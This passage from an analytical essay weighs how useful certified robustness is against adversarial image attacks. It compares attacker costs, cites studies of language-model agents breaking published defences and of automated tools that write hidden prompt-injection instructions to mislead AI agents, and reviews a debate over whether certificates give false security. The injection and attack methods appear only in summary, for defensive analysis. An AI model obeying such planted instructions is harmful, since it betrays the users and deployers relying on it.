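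Small changes are now within reach of ordinary criminals, as the objection says, but that doesn't mean certificates would cover them. For the version of the attack that needs no trials on the target, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report image quality that corresponds to an L2 size of about 12, four times a certified radius of 3. Spread evenly, a change within that radius could alter each value by only about two levels, half the smallest size in the table. At two levels, the attack would probably fail on most pictures even without a certificate. An attacker who switched to calculated changes would use 16 levels because attacks of that size work.

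An attacker who has the model's parameters can do much more by changing pixels by two intensity levels than one who doesn't. A certificate is therefore most useful for models that attackers can download or steal.

### Whether AI agents change the costs

Calculated attacks used to require a specialist. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could independently break published defences against small changes. The best agent broke 75% of the simplified exercises but only 13% of the real defences, and a stronger language model broke 21% of the real defences. Models have improved greatly since, so today's agents would probably do better.

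But agents also make other attacks cheaper. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes an automated system that writes hidden instructions to mislead AI agents. Training it cost about $20 plus a coding-assistant subscription, while earlier reinforcement-learning methods could cost more than $100. A few months later, *AutoPI* (2026) reported a method that needs no training and uses about 0.6 seconds of GPU time per attempt, compared with about 14 for the older system. A certificate for a few replaced words doesn't cover these attacks, which consist of ordinary text.

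If attackers choose the cheapest method, their choice depends on how the costs of the two kinds of attack compare. Agents have made both cheaper, but none of this evidence shows that calculated image changes have become cheaper than a sticker.

Attacks on a single valuable target might be an exception. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that criminals have relied on generic schemes such as ransomware because tailoring an attack to each victim cost too much, and that AI agents will lower this cost. Careful perturbations make more sense for tailored attacks than for mass advertising. This is a forecast, though, and the paper mainly discusses what agents do after breaking into a system.

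In some fields, such as network intrusion detection, attackers can't easily calculate perturbations. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) point out that outsiders can't see inside a company's detector or send it test inputs. The measurements the detector uses also depend on one another, so an attacker can't adjust them freely. They consider simple changes made without knowledge of the model a more practical threat. Their argument draws partly on an earlier finding by Apruzzese and colleagues, so it isn't independent evidence about what attackers do.

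Certificates could cover a large share of attacks in settings where attackers have to keep their changes small. For example, if a doctor looks at the same scan as the model, the doctor would notice a sticker. To cover the attacks that remain, the certified radius would have to be larger than any change the doctor could miss, and at present it usually isn't.

### A minimum requirement or a false sense of security

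Mangal and colleagues call small-ball robustness a minimum requirement. Their argument depends on whether attackers can make small changes, not on how often they do. In tests on GPT-5 and two other commercial models, changes of 8 levels were enough to fool two of the three on many pictures, so the concern is not only theoretical.

They also call robustness to small changes the "bedrock" for other kinds of robustness. Researchers who want to certify rotation, for example, can put the small ball around the angle instead of the pixels, and Li and colleagues built their rotation certificates from ordinary L2 ones. Work on small changes has therefore helped produce proofs of robustness to rotation, a technique that a quarter of the adverts used.

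They also argue that if changes that mean nothing to people alter the label, the model must be relying on the wrong features, like a dog classifier that looks for tennis balls. And they cite research in which more accurate vision models allowed stronger safety proofs for a whole machine. These are good reasons to want a robust model, but a model can be robust without a certificate.

Cullen and colleagues worry that words such as "certified" and "guarantee" suggest complete protection, and that a deployer who believes this may see no need for other security measures. They accept that a certificate can improve security somewhat, but think the likely result is "security theater". As an extreme example, they describe a classifier that gives the same answer with 75% confidence for every possible input, which would have a certificate for every input despite being useless.

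Their evidence that deployers will be misled is mostly an analogy with privacy technology, where companies may be tempted to use formal guarantees as advertising. They don't describe a deployer who dropped other protections because of a certificate. Such cases may be rare because hardly anyone uses certified defences in practice, as Mangal and colleagues acknowledge.

The two groups agree on what a certificate proves but disagree about whether deployers will add certificates to their other protections or use them as a substitute. Neither group has data on this. Substitution is dangerous because certificates cover few of the attacks seen in the field. A company that stopped checking for stickers because its filter had an L2 certificate would give up protection against a third of the adverts for protection against a type that nobody found. Cullen and colleagues ask researchers to present certificates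 as assurances tied to a particular threat model, size of change and source of data.

### Two claims for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues, which has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an L2 radius of 0.14, could support this claim:

> The network correctly labels at least 80% of pictures from the same source as the CIFAR-10 test set, even if an attacker who knows everything about the network changes each picture by an L2 distance of up to 0.14.

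The figure is slightly below 81.7% because the test set is only a sample. Mangal and colleagues suggest correcting for this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error. For 10,000 test pictures and 95% confidence, the correction lowers the figure by 1.2 percentage points. The claim also assumes that nobody used the test pictures to choose the network's settings, and that changes of this size never alter what a picture shows.

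The same certificate does not support this claim:

> The network has a robustness certificate, so attackers cannot make it mislabel pictures.

Even within the radius, the certificate leaves nearly a fifth of pictures unprotected, and it gives no protection against the stickers, rotations and visible noise in the table. To defend the second claim, the deployer would need much higher certified accuracy and evidence that nobody can change a picture by more than 0.14. A change of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, shifts each pixel value by about two thirds of one brightness level. Anyone who can upload a file can make a larger change.
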